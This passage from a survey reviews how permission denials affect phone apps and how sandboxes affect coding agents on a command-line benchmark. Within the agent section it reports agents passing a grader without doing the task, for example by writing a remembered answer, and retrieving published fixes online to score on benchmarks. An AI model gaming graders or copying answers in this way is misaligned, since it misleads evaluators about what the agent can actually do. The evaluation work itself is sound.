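*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem with an experiment. It used working imitations of 30 apps, each in four versions. The versions differed in whether the app asked for a permission as soon as it opened or when the user reached the feature that needed it, and in whether it first gave a one-sentence explanation. Each of 473 people recruited online used four apps, one in each version, with a goal such as holding a conference call, and then said whether they would grant the permission.

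The predicted approval rate was 74% when the app asked at the start without an explanation, and 92% when it asked at the relevant moment with one. Explanations affected approval more than timing did. They also raised people's ratings of how well informed they felt, by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale when the request came at the start and by about 0.3 points when it came at the relevant moment. Neither timing nor explanations gave people a greater sense of control.

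However, many participants had not taken in the explanation. When the researchers asked what it had said, only 49% of the answers were at least partly correct, and 45% were unrelated. As before, some participants misunderstood who writes these explanations, with 37% attributing them to the phone's operating system.

The experiment also can't show whether people made better decisions, because approval was never clearly the wrong choice. The researchers wrote plausible explanations after checking each app's code and description. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose people receive 100 requests, of which they would want to grant 80 and refuse 20 if they knew everything relevant. The approval rate can rise from 74% to 92% in very different ways:

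| | Approval rate | Wanted requests refused | Unwanted requests approved |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| No explanation | 74% | 16 | 10 |
| Explanation that informs | 92% | 0 | 12 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 92% | 8 | 20 |

The informative explanation cuts mistakes from 26 to 12, while the reassuring one raises them to 28 and users grant every bad request. To distinguish the two kinds of explanation, a test must include requests people should refuse, some of them with misleading explanations. Such explanations are common. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps that found a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect.

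Many "just-in-time" permission requests also come too early. Elbitar and colleagues ran thousands of popular Android apps automatically and found 2,569 permission requests, 70% of which appeared as soon as the app opened, before the user had done anything to show what the permission was for. Only 16% of the requests had an explanation, and only about half of those explanations gave a reason. The true share of early requests is probably lower than 70%, because the software could not get past login screens and so missed later requests.

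### Whether people know and revise what they have granted

Saved answers would matter less if people remembered them and corrected the ones they regretted. Most users in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* regarded granting a permission as their own choice and responsibility. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, tested whether people keep track of these choices. They followed 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks in 2022. A research app asked participants daily whether particular apps on their phone currently had particular permissions, and compared the answers with the actual settings:

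| Actual setting | Said the app had access | Said it did not | Didn't know |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Access granted (2,153 questions) | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Access denied (2,242 questions) | 31% | 34% | 36% |

People were more likely to say that an app had access when it did, so they knew a little about what apps could access, but not much. The 21% is the most worrying figure, because these people believed an app could not use data that it could in fact use.

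The test was hard because participants had 99 apps on average, with about 300 permissions granted across those apps, and some questions separated permissions that a single prompt combines, such as reading and changing contacts. Someone who had answered the original prompt sensibly could still fail to recall an app's setting.

The same research app checked the settings every two hours and found 2,866 changes, 1,802 of them revocations. Users answered questions about 682 of the revocations. In about half of the cases they said they didn't need the feature, in about a third they mentioned privacy, and in a fifth they said they hadn't thought about it. The revocations rarely affected what people mainly used the app for. Someone who only watches videos on TikTok, for instance, can revoke its camera access without losing anything they use.

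These totals probably overstate how actively people manage their permissions. People often changed several permissions in a single visit to an app's settings, about four on average, and each change counted separately. Some changes were first decisions about newly installed apps. Android itself may have made others by ending a one-time grant or withdrawing permissions from an unused app, although the researchers found few signs of this. Daily questions about permissions may also have prompted people to review their settings.

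Of the 108 participants who had ever used Android's permission manager, 84 said they opened it less than once a month. That is hard to reconcile with nearly 14 revocations per person in two weeks.

Cao and colleagues provide a check because they recorded what people did in the settings menu. People made only 8% of their decisions there, and 40% of those revoked an earlier grant. This comes to roughly 1,160 revocations among 1,719 people in 30 days, or about two for every three people. At this rate, even if each revocation removed four permissions, a user with 300 permissions would still have more than 95% of them after three months.

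## Measuring what refusals cost phone apps and what harm they prevented

Studies of permission prompts usually collect no data after the user taps a button. They can show that people refuse about one request in six, but not whether the app still worked afterwards or whether less data left the phone. To find out, researchers have to run the same app with and without the permission and compare what it does.

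A refusal can crash an app or disable one of its features, such as voice recording in a messaging app. It may also have no visible effect, perhaps because the app didn't need the data or because the test never reached the feature that did. Most studies detect only some of these outcomes, which helps explain why their estimates of the damage range from 6% to 70% of apps.

### Comparing apps with and without their data

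*These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For* (Hornyack, Han and colleagues, 2011) described AppFence, a modified version of Android that restricts apps in two ways. It can give an app fake data, such as an empty contact list, a fixed location or an invented device number. Or it can let the app read the real data, track it through the app's code, and block any network message that contains it.

The researchers tested what this did to 50 popular apps:

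1. For each app they wrote a script that performed its main tasks, with an average of 24 commands such as tapping a button.
2. They ran the script without restrictions and took a screenshot after every command.
3. They ran the same script again with fake data or blocking turned on.
4. Software put the matching screenshots side by side and highlighted the differences. The researchers then graded each app by the worst effect they saw.

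They repeated every test at least once, because an app can behave differently from one run to the next even without restrictions.

| Worst effect on the app | Fake data | Private data blocked to all servers | Private data blocked to advertising and analytics servers only |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| No visible change | 28 | 16 | 45 |
| Only the advertisements disappeared | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Lost a secondary feature | 14 | 10 | 0 |
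| Crashed or failed at its main purpose | 8 | 13 | 1 |

The block in the last column offers the least protection, even though its tradeoff appears favorable. An app could still send the data to its own server, which could then pass it to the advertiser.

Hornyack and colleagues report that 56% of apps had no side effects when given fake data, compared with 32% when AppFence blocked them from sending private data to any server. But the 32% leaves out apps that lost only their advertisements, and the researchers say elsewhere that they do not consider this a side effect. Including those apps raises the figure to 27 out of 50 (54%), close to the 56% for fake data, although fake data still broke fewer apps.

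If each app used whichever method suited it better, 33 of the 50 (66%) could run without losing anything the user wanted. The other 17 had a feature that required the data to leave the phone, such as searching for nearby shops on a remote server. Unless developers redesigned the app and its server, the user had to choose between that feature and privacy.

The 66% figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the better method after seeing the results. But they chose apps that requested many permissions and sent out sensitive data, so ordinary apps would probably lose less. The scripts took only three and a half minutes on average, so they would have missed problems in rarely used features.

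Some of the damage was unrelated to the protected data. When one app failed to reach an advertising server, it treated the phone as offline and stopped using the network entirely.

### Crashes and lost features after a refusal

Unlike AppFence, which misled apps, a phone that refuses a permission often returns an error. In *Quantifying the Effects of Removing Permissions from Android Applications* (2013), Kennedy, Gustafson and Chen tested how apps respond to refusals by removing one permission from each of about 700 randomly chosen apps. Their software opened each app's screens, tapped on them at random, and checked the system log for crashes.

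Of the 662 apps in the final count, 39 (5.9%) crashed because of the missing permission. Removing access to contacts crashed 20 of 96 apps, and removing precise location crashed 13 of 99. Removing the camera or microphone crashed none, because Android then behaves as if the phone has no such hardware. A camera app keeps running but can't take a picture, so counting only crashes misses this loss of function.

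The researchers also counted only crashes logged as caused by a missing permission, so they may have missed apps that crashed a moment later because they had no data to work with. Comparing total crashes would not have solved this, because random tapping causes so many crashes that the effect of one permission is hard to see. In the contacts group, total crashes fell from 633 to 561 after the researchers removed the permission.

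In *revDroid* (2016), Fang, Han and colleagues examined apps' code instead of running the apps, and found that 70% of 248 popular apps contained at least one place where a refusal could cause an error the app did not handle. The 70% covers anything that might go wrong in the code, including on screens that few people open, while the 5.9% covers only what went wrong in a short test. Fang and colleagues also collected their apps in September 2015, only four months after developers first received the Android version that lets users refuse individual permissions.

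A later tool found fewer faults, though in a different kind of app. *APER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched 214 open-source apps and found 34 permission bugs, most of which could cause a crash or other abnormal behavior. These bugs affected at most one app in six, but the tool can't find every bug.

Fang and colleagues found that most apps that caught the error avoided a crash but did nothing useful, so the user may tap a button and see no response. Of 132 malware samples, 73% handled every possible refusal, compared with 30% of the popular apps, probably because malware makers wanted their apps to run on as many phones as possible.

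Researchers can find lost features by asking people to use the restricted app. In *To Permit or Not to Permit, That is the Usability Question*, Ismail, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) did this with 555 people and three apps: Facebook Messenger, Instagram and Twitter. They made versions of each app with different combinations of permissions removed and gave each person one version to install. Participants then tried a list of tasks, such as taking and posting a picture, and rated each from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy).

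Removing camera access lowered Instagram's average rating from 5.9 to 4.1, while removing access to contacts did not significantly change the rating of any of the three apps. The researchers conclude that people can refuse some permissions without making an app less usable.

That conclusion is too strong for some of the cases the paper counts. Each version had only 13 to 18 testers, so a substantial loss could fail to reach statistical significance. Removing the microphone from Messenger caused a significant drop in its rating, from 5.32 to 4.09. Removing location lowered the rating to 4.25, but that drop was not significant, and the paper treats it as a case without a tradeoff. Removing the camera, microphone and contacts together lowered Twitter's rating from 5.71 to 4.76. This drop was not significant either, although it left the rating just below 4.8, the researchers' score for an average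 task.

Another problem with the contacts result is that 47% of participants skipped the task that used contacts, which the researchers had made optional to protect privacy. Twitter's results exclude the most damaging refusal the researchers had found. Removing the app's access to location disabled it so thoroughly in early trials that they left this refusal out of the experiment.

### Data that leaves by another route

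A refusal prevents no harm if the app can get the same information another way. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, ran more than 88,000 Android apps on monitored phones and searched their network traffic for protected data that the apps had no permission to read. They found some apps that obtained locations and device identifiers through gaps in Android, and others that received them from a second app with the necessary permission.

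Estimates of the problem's scale depend heavily on the method. For one of these routes, Reardon and colleagues saw 42 apps use it (about 0.05%) but found code that could use it in 12,408 (14%). The lower figure misses apps that needed more use before they sent anything, and the higher one includes code that may never run. The researchers reported the gaps to Google, so the figures describe Android at the time.

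Location is especially hard to protect because a phone's surroundings can reveal it. *Your Signal, Their Data* (Girish, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 third-party software kits that scan for nearby wireless devices, and found the kits in nearly 10,000 Android apps. Google has tightened the rules for such scans several times, but phones running older versions of Android still follow the older rules. An app on such a phone could work out the location even when the permission log shows that its location request was refused.

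Researchers need to inspect an app's traffic because developers' statements about data collection can be inaccurate. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, checked iPhone apps against the privacy labels that Apple requires developers to fill in. About 22% of the apps were labeled as collecting no data, but 69% of those contacted a known tracking company's server as soon as they were opened.

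### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's App Tracking Transparency is the closest thing to a natural experiment on permissions. Since April 2021, an iPhone app has had to ask before it tracks someone across other companies' apps and websites. Apple changed the rule for all apps on a known date, and Android had no equivalent prompt, so researchers can compare iPhone apps before and after the change, and with Android apps.

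If the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a random number that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps. An app that never asks doesn't get the identifier either. Apple's store rules also forbid apps from identifying a phone by other means, but the phone can't fully prevent this, so enforcement depends on Apple catching violations.

Estimates of the share of users who agreed to tracking range from 5% to about half. Kollnig and colleagues cite early reports that 60% to 95% of users refused. The analytics firm Branch put the share who agreed at 25% in 2021, according to AppleInsider's *App Tracking Transparency having big impact on ad effectiveness*. About three years after the launch, another firm, AppsFlyer, reported 51% for gaming apps, according to App Developer Magazine's *ATT user opt in insights from AppsFlyer*.

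These figures may differ because attitudes changed over three years, but also because they cover different people. AppsFlyer's 51% includes only users who saw the prompt. Many never do, because iPhone users can stop all apps from asking, as Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) note in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*. Suppose a game has 100 users, 30 have turned off all such requests, and 20 stop playing before the game asks. If 25 of the remaining 50 agree, the agreement rate is 50% among users who saw the prompt but 25% among all users.

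The choice of apps also affects the result. Of the gaming developers in AppsFlyer's data, 84% used the prompt. In the broader sample that Kollnig and colleagues downloaded in October 2021, only 25% of apps had declared that they might show it.

#### What happened to tracking

Kollnig and colleagues compared two versions of 1,685 iPhone apps, one from before the new rules and one updated to comply with them. They ran each version for 30 seconds, without touching the screen, and recorded its network traffic. They allowed tracking on the phone running the old versions and refused it on the phone running the new ones.

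Before the change, 26% of apps sent out the advertising identifier, and afterwards none did. This is the firmest result in the study because the researchers could look for a specific number in the traffic. But it doesn't measure the effect of users refusing permission. About half the apps contained the code needed to read the identifier, and only about half as many had declared that they might ask for permission. The rest lost access without any user making a decision, so much of the drop came from the new default.

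Other measures of tracking barely moved or went up. The average number of tracking libraries in an app was 3.7 before and 3.6 after. The number of tracking companies' domains that an app contacted on opening rose from 4.0 to 4.7, but this doesn't show that tracking increased. Google had reorganized its services, and the share of apps contacting one of its domains rose from 4% to 47%, which accounts for more than half of the increase.

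The share of apps sending out the phone's model rose from 60% to 75%, which is more worrying because companies can combine such details to recognize a phone without its identifier. Nine apps broke Apple's rules by obtaining a shared identifier from the servers of Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers told Apple, and when they looked again less than three months later, some of the apps were still fetching the identifier. Others were exchanging messages of about the same size with a new Umeng address, with extra encryption that hid the contents.

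The comparison has other weaknesses. The two phones ran different versions of Apple's software, and developers had made other changes to their apps between the two versions. The researchers ran each app for thirty seconds without tapping anything, which misses most of what an app does. They could see what data reached a company but not whether the company then linked it to a person.

The timing of a comparison also matters. *The AppChk Crowd-Sourcing Platform* (2021) compared apps on successive versions of iOS and found no clear trend toward less tracking. But the paper came out the month the prompt became mandatory, so it could test only whether developers had changed their apps in advance.

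Finally, a user who refuses tracking may expect more privacy than Apple promises. Apple's definition of tracking covers combining data from different companies for advertising, and sharing data with brokers. It does not cover a company that builds a profile of a user from data in its own apps, and Kollnig and colleagues argue that the definition exempts Apple's advertising business.

#### What happened to developers' income

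The effect on developers is much less certain, because researchers rarely see what an app earns. Cheyre and colleagues recount that critics, including Meta, predicted the prompt would harm the whole app market. Kollnig and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* estimate that leading technology companies would lose about $10 billion, and the newspaper's later report that the effect was smaller than feared, but neither covers ordinary developers.

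The best measurements are of advertising. *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024) compared the same advertisers' Facebook advertisements designed to produce sales, which rely heavily on data from outside Facebook, with those designed only to attract clicks. After Apple's change, the click rate of the sales advertisements fell by 37.1% relative to the others. This is good evidence that targeting got worse, but developers' income also depends on how many advertisements they show and what advertisers pay for them.

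If developers had lost a lot of advertising income, some might have started charging for their apps. Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* looked for this in more than 580,000 iPhone apps, using apps in Google's store as a comparison. According to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds* (2026), the latest version of the study covers four years after the change and found that only 0.07% of apps moved to paid downloads, while data collection rose.

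Apps barely shifted toward charging users, but developers may still have lost revenue. They may have kept their apps free because they expected few people to pay. Comparisons with Android could exaggerate what iPhone developers lost. Kollnig and colleagues cite reports that marketing companies moved spending from iPhones to Android after the change. If those reports are right, Android developers gained from the same policy, which would widen the gap between the platforms.

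### Why a refused request is not a prevented harm

Counting every refused request as harm prevented can overstate the benefit, as measurements by Hornyack and colleagues show. Before building AppFence, they used 110 apps for about five minutes each and tracked what data left the phone. Twenty-nine of the apps had permission to read contacts, but only seven sent any out. Two of the seven did so to run a search involving contacts, and three did so because the user had asked.

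The remaining two were clear abuses. One uploaded contacts before asking the user to agree, and the other uploaded phone numbers from the entire address book without notice. Refusing all 29 apps would have prevented these two unwanted transfers but interfered with five that served a purpose for the user. Longer tests might have found more transfers of both kinds. Refusing location access would have had a different effect, since 45 of the 73 apps with that permission sent the location out, 30 of them to advertising or analytics companies.

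Counting blocked attempts to read data is even less informative. An app that tries to read the phone's location every minute produces 1,440 refusals a day, while one that tries to copy the address book produces a single refusal that may matter more. A better measure is which data reached which recipient with and without the restriction, after checking for other routes the data could take.

Even that measures exposure rather than harm, because none of these studies followed the data far enough to see whether anyone was stalked, overcharged or embarrassed as a result. Researchers infer the harm from the kind of data and who received it, which is reasonable for ranking risks but can't show how much harm refusing a permission prevented. Some harm from agents is easier to observe, because a deleted file is a loss in itself, but the harm from data an agent leaks is just as hard to observe as it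 is with apps.

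## Measuring how many tasks an agent loses inside a sandbox

To measure how denying a permission affects a phone app, researchers ran the same app with and without the permission. An agent can be tested the same way, by running it on the same tasks with and without the sandbox, and the results are easier to score because many programming tasks come with automatic tests. Usage records can't replace this comparison. Permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic sandboxed Claude Code, but that count doesn't show which tasks the agent can no longer finish.

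Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, made this comparison for 12 coding agents. They built Boundary-Bench, software that adds security limits to an existing benchmark. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a model and a harness, and keep both fixed.
2. Run the same tasks without restrictions, then under policies that each add limits to the one before.
3. Before each run, confirm that every limit works.
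4. Find out which tasks are still possible under the strictest policy.
5. Repair any grader that rejects a valid solution, and use the repaired grader under every policy.
6. Compare success and cost with the unrestricted runs.

### The agents, the tasks and the limits

The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs such as compiling a program, recovering lost changes to a project or setting up a web server. Each task has an instruction, a container with the necessary files, a time limit, a grader and a reference solution. Terminal-Bench (2026) had repaired 28 of these tasks in May because some depended on downloads that had changed, allowed too little time or memory, or had graders that did not match the instructions.

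Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 model-harness pairs. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and four other models in Terminus-2. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

Keeping the model fixed can be difficult. Anthropic's safety filters flagged many requests to Claude Fable 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of that pair's requests instead. The researchers kept these runs because a company using the model would get the same mixture of the two models.

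The unrestricted policy, called "control", gave the agent root, the Linux administrator account that can change anything on the machine. The limits in the strictest policy came from a catalog of security controls by the US standards agency NIST, though the researchers do not claim that the policy complies with the catalog.

| | Control | Non-root | Strict ("NIST-derived high") |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
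| Network | Open | Open | 205 approved domains, plus the harness maker's own server |
| Files | Writable | Writable, within an ordinary user's rights | Writable only in the project, temporary folders and the harness's own folders |
| Privileges | Root | Ordinary user who can't become root | Ordinary user, and no program can gain extra privileges |

The operating system enforced these limits on the agent and on any program it started. The researchers did not tell the agents about the limits, so an agent discovered them through ordinary errors, such as a refused download or a read-only folder. The agents also worked unattended, so nobody could grant an exception. This makes Boundary-Bench's setup stricter than Codex's usual one, in which the agent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox. Allowing exceptions should reduce the number of lost tasks, but it gives people more requests to review.

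Before each run, the software tried operations that the policy should block, then tried to get around the limits, for example by contacting a server through its IP address. It also checked that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, the researchers discarded that sandbox and started another. Without these checks, a limit that silently failed would seem to cause no lost tasks, and one that blocked too much would make the policy seem to cause more lost tasks than it did.

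### Which tasks are still possible

A strict policy can make a task impossible, however good the agent is. To find such tasks, Davidovich and colleagues replayed the reference solution to each of the 89 tasks under the strict policy, and 50 still worked. For 32 others, they wrote a new solution that obeyed the policy, usually by unpacking software inside the project folder instead of installing it for the whole machine.

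They found no solution for the remaining seven tasks. Six require the agent to write to a protected folder, for example to install a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh, counting the tokens in a dataset, needs a file from the model and data sharing site Hugging Face, which was not on the approved list.

The researchers also found five graders that failed runs in which the agent had met the task's goal. One task asks the agent to build the SQLite database program and make it available as a command. Agents did so inside the project folder, but the grader checked only the root user's program locations, so all 36 runs under the strict policy failed. With the grader repaired, 80.6% passed, compared with 97.2% in the control condition.

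Repairs could only make a grader accept more locations, and every other check stayed the same. Of the other four repaired tasks, only one improved, from 0% to 19.4%. On another, the agents calculated the right answers but installed a statistics library where only their own script could find it. The grader still failed them because the task required that other programs could use the library.

Graders can also pass runs in which the agent didn't do the task. For the token-counting task, the grader checked only whether the answer file contained the correct number. In at least 13 runs under the strict policy, the agent couldn't download the data but passed by writing that number, probably from memory.

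The grader should run outside the sandbox, as it did in Boundary-Bench, because otherwise the evaluator may mistake the grader's failure for the agent's. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) regraded accepted solutions from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, with the grader's network turned off. All 59 solutions that this could affect still passed, but a sample that small can't rule out a failure rate of almost 5%.

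In a separate set of tasks chosen as likely to cause trouble, the grader had only the libraries used by the reference solution. It rejected 6 of 15 valid solutions because they needed other library versions. All six passed once the researchers supplied them.

### How much success and cost changed

Davidovich and colleagues define the two changes as follows:

- Change in success = success rate under the policy − success rate in control, in percentage points.
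- Change in cost = (cost under the policy − cost in control) ÷ cost in control, as a percentage.

The success rate is the share of runs that pass, and the cost is the money spent on model calls, including calls in failed runs. The table shows the effect of the strict policy on all 89 tasks and on the 82 that remained possible under it. These figures use the original graders.

| Model | Success, 89 tasks | Points lost | Cost rise | Points lost, 82 tasks | Cost rise, 82 tasks |
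| :-- | :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% to 55.1% | 18.3 | 21% | 13.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% to 53.9% | 18.0 | 16% | 12.2 | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% to 54.7% | 17.6 | 47% | 12.2 | 20% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% to 55.8% | 17.6 | 31% | 13.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% to 40.4% | 16.5 | 34% | 11.8 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% to 63.3% | 15.7 | 23% | 9.7 | 24% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% to 44.2% | 15.4 | 36% | 10.9 | 5% |
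| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% to 65.2% | 12.3 | 35% | 6.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% to 63.3% | 11.6 | 33% | 4.1 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% to 67.8% | 11.2 | 19% | 4.0 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% to 74.2% | 9.7 | 29% | 3.2 | 24% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% to 74.9% | 7.1 | 167% | 2.4 | 68% |

Every pair completed fewer tasks and cost more inside the sandbox. Across all 89 tasks, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but by far the largest increase in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points and had the smallest increase in cost.

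Roughly half of the apparent loss came from impossible tasks and faulty graders. Averaged over the 12 pairs, success fell by about 14 percentage points on all 89 tasks but by 8.6 points on the 82 that the solvability check found possible. With the repaired graders, the fall was 7.4 points, from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The impossible tasks still matter to a company whose real work includes similar tasks. A better model wouldn't help, so the company would have to change the policy or the task. An evaluator should report both figures.

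The check can also change which model looks best. Under the strict policy, Grok 4.5 passed 200 of its 267 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 198, at less than half the cost. Someone who cared only about success rate would choose Grok, but its entire lead came from tasks the researchers had judged impossible. On the 82 possible tasks, both models passed 195 runs.

Grok passed five runs on those seven tasks, and the token-counting task can account for at most three of those passes. In the other passing runs, Grok either found a legitimate solution that the researchers had missed or satisfied the grader without doing the work. Researchers can prove that a task is possible by solving it, but an agent may still solve a task they judged impossible.

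### Why agents failed and why costs rose

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the failed runs by when they ended. A timeout used at least 95% of the task's time limit. An early stop was among the shortest tenth of runs for its task. They counted the remaining failures as wrong solutions, apart from a few technical errors. On the 82 possible tasks, the results were:

| Policy | Passed | Timed out | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
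| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. The agents almost never gave up sooner. Runs that passed took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens than passing runs by the same pair on the same task in the control condition.

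The number of timeouts depends on the time limit as well as the sandbox. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that giving agents more time on Terminal-Bench eliminated a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT-5.4. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since set an eight-hour limit for every task, which the best models rarely exceed. A sandbox that slows an agent down will similarly make it fail more tasks if the limit is tight, but may only cost more money if the limit is generous. Evaluators should therefore use the time limit that applies in real use.

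To find out what the money was spent on, the researchers chose two tasks and ran GPT-5.6 Luna on each 100 times in the control condition and 100 times under the strict policy. The success rate stayed at about 84% for compiling a program called CompCert, but fell from 90% to 29% for training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks.

They then read all 200 runs under the strict policy and attributed 97% of the effect on cost to workarounds. When an agent couldn't install a tool the usual way, it built it from source, and when it couldn't download data, it looked for a substitute. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones because the agent had usually built the workaround before it failed.

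Workarounds are especially wasteful when the task is impossible. Grok 4.5 spent $1.28 on one pass through the seven impossible tasks in the control condition and $47.85 under the strict policy. This increase accounts for 60% of its total rise in cost. An agent that knew about the limits, or could stop and ask for an exception, might avoid much of this expense, but Boundary-Bench did not test either option.

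#### Predicting which tasks a policy will affect

The reference solutions predicted well which tasks agents would fail more often under the strict policy. Agents' success rate barely changed on the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked, going from 73.8% to 71.8%. It fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, which accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. Averaged over tasks and pairs, a run cost 1.14 times as much as in the control condition on the 50 tasks and 2.59 times as much on the 32.

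The two groups were about equally hard in the control condition, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference. Replaying a reference solution requires no model calls, so a company could cheaply estimate the effect of a proposed sandbox by first running its own build scripts and past solutions inside it. The estimate is imperfect because agents may not follow the same steps as the script, and Boundary-Bench tested this method on only one set of tasks.

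Counting blocked actions is less useful. Under the strict policy, a third of the runs with complete records hit at least one limit. Runs that hit the network limit had an average of 10.5 refusals, and an estimated 62% of all network refusals came from repeat attempts to reach a destination the sandbox had already blocked. Package installers often retry automatically, so many refusals may come from a single failed download. Five tasks produced more than half of all blocked actions.

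### Cost per solved task

An agent that costs more and solves fewer tasks is worse in two ways, and cost per solved task combines them:

Cost per solved task = total cost ÷ (number of tasks × success rate)

The total includes failed runs, because the user pays for those too. Davidovich and colleagues report the average cost of one pass through all 89 tasks, which gives these results for two of the pairs:

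| Pair and policy | Tasks solved per pass | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, control | 64.0 | $13.28 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, strict | 48.0 | $15.41 | $0.32 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, control | 73.0 | $46.20 | $0.63 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, strict | 66.7 | $123.49 | $1.85 |

The strict policy raised Luna's cost per solved task by 55%, although its total cost rose by only 16%. Grok's cost per solved task nearly tripled. On the 82 possible tasks, the increases were 32% for Luna and 73% for Grok.

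Total cost can fall when an agent solves fewer tasks. The researchers also ran Luna in Grok Build, where it did badly even without restrictions. Under the strict policy, its total cost fell by 20%, from $12.85 to $10.26, but its success rate fell from 34.5% to 25.5%. The cost per solved task therefore rose from 42 to 45 cents.

The agent with the lowest cost per solved task isn't always the best choice. Under the strict policy, Grok solved about 19 more tasks than Luna for an extra $108, or roughly $5.80 per additional task. That is cheap if a programmer would otherwise have to do those tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a better buy than Grok because it solved almost as many tasks for $58.88.

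The harness also affected how much Grok lost under the restrictions. It lost 7.1 points in Grok Build and 13.9 in Codex. The loss therefore depends on both the model and the harness, so an evaluator who changes either one has to measure it again.

### Network limits and copied answers

An agent with open internet access may find the answer to a benchmark task online. Blocking the network then lowers its score without making it less capable of new work, so the fall in score overstates how much capability the agent loses.

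This effect can be large. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a test by the coding company Cursor on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from public projects that have already made the required change. Cursor removed each project's later history and blocked the network except for approved package sites. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. In a separate audit of unrestricted runs, a model judged that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes.

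Some of the fall may be a real loss, since the restrictions could also have blocked useful documentation. Cursor also changed network access and the project's history at the same time, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than one point under the same restrictions, so the restrictions did not make the tasks much harder for every agent.

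*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found the same problem in a related benchmark. With web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 runs (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Blocking the network would therefore have lowered the DeepSeek and Qwen scores much more than the Claude scores, for reasons unrelated to the models' ability to work offline. Liu and Han discarded all of these scores and repeated the work without web access.

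Evaluators can read the logs to count how often an agent needed the network. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, audited 683 offline runs on tasks that no agent had completed acceptably. The agent hit a network block in 73 of them, but only 10 of those runs involved looking for outside information that a correct answer required. In most of the others, the agent was trying to install packages or run checks. In an earlier trial with web access, 26 of 85 runs retrieved the published answer.

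Another option is to use tasks that nobody has solved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Max 82 open research problems with and without web access. Qwen solved five either way, according to the model that graded the answers, but made substantial partial progress on 68 with web access and 59 without. Web access seems to have helped somewhat even with no answer to copy, though this was a single comparison with one model.

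Boundary-Bench left GitHub reachable under all three policies, so any solutions agents copied from it would have raised scores under all three. Agents could reach other websites only under the two looser policies. Companies can avoid the problem by testing on recent tasks from their own private projects.

### Which limits caused the loss

Most of the fall in success came from taking away root access. On the 82 possible tasks, this alone lowered success from 72.5% to 66.9%, and adding all the network and file limits lowered it only slightly further, to 65.1%. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop usually runs under the programmer's own account, without root access. For that programmer, the 1.8-point drop from adding the network and file limits is probably a better guide than the full 7.4-point drop.

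The order in which researchers add restrictions affects how many lost tasks they attribute to each one. Suppose a task's usual solution needs both root access and a website that the network limit blocks. If the researchers remove root access first, the agent fails before they restrict the network, so the network limit appears to have no effect. If they restrict the network first, they attribute the failure to that limit instead. To separate the effects, an evaluator could test each limit alone and then all of them together.

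*Aletheia* (2026) applies a similar idea to single permissions. It runs a coding task with and without a permission and uses the task's tests to see whether the agent needed that permission. The tests must cover everything the user wanted. If the user asked the agent to publish a file and the tests don't check that step, permission to upload will look unnecessary.

Limiting an agent's tools may cause it to fail fewer tasks than limiting what it can reach. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports an experiment in which making two agents do everything through a code-running tool changed how they worked and what they cost, but not how many tasks they passed. Code can usually read and edit the same files as the tools it replaces, but an agent may have no substitute for a website that a sandbox blocks.

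### How precise the results are

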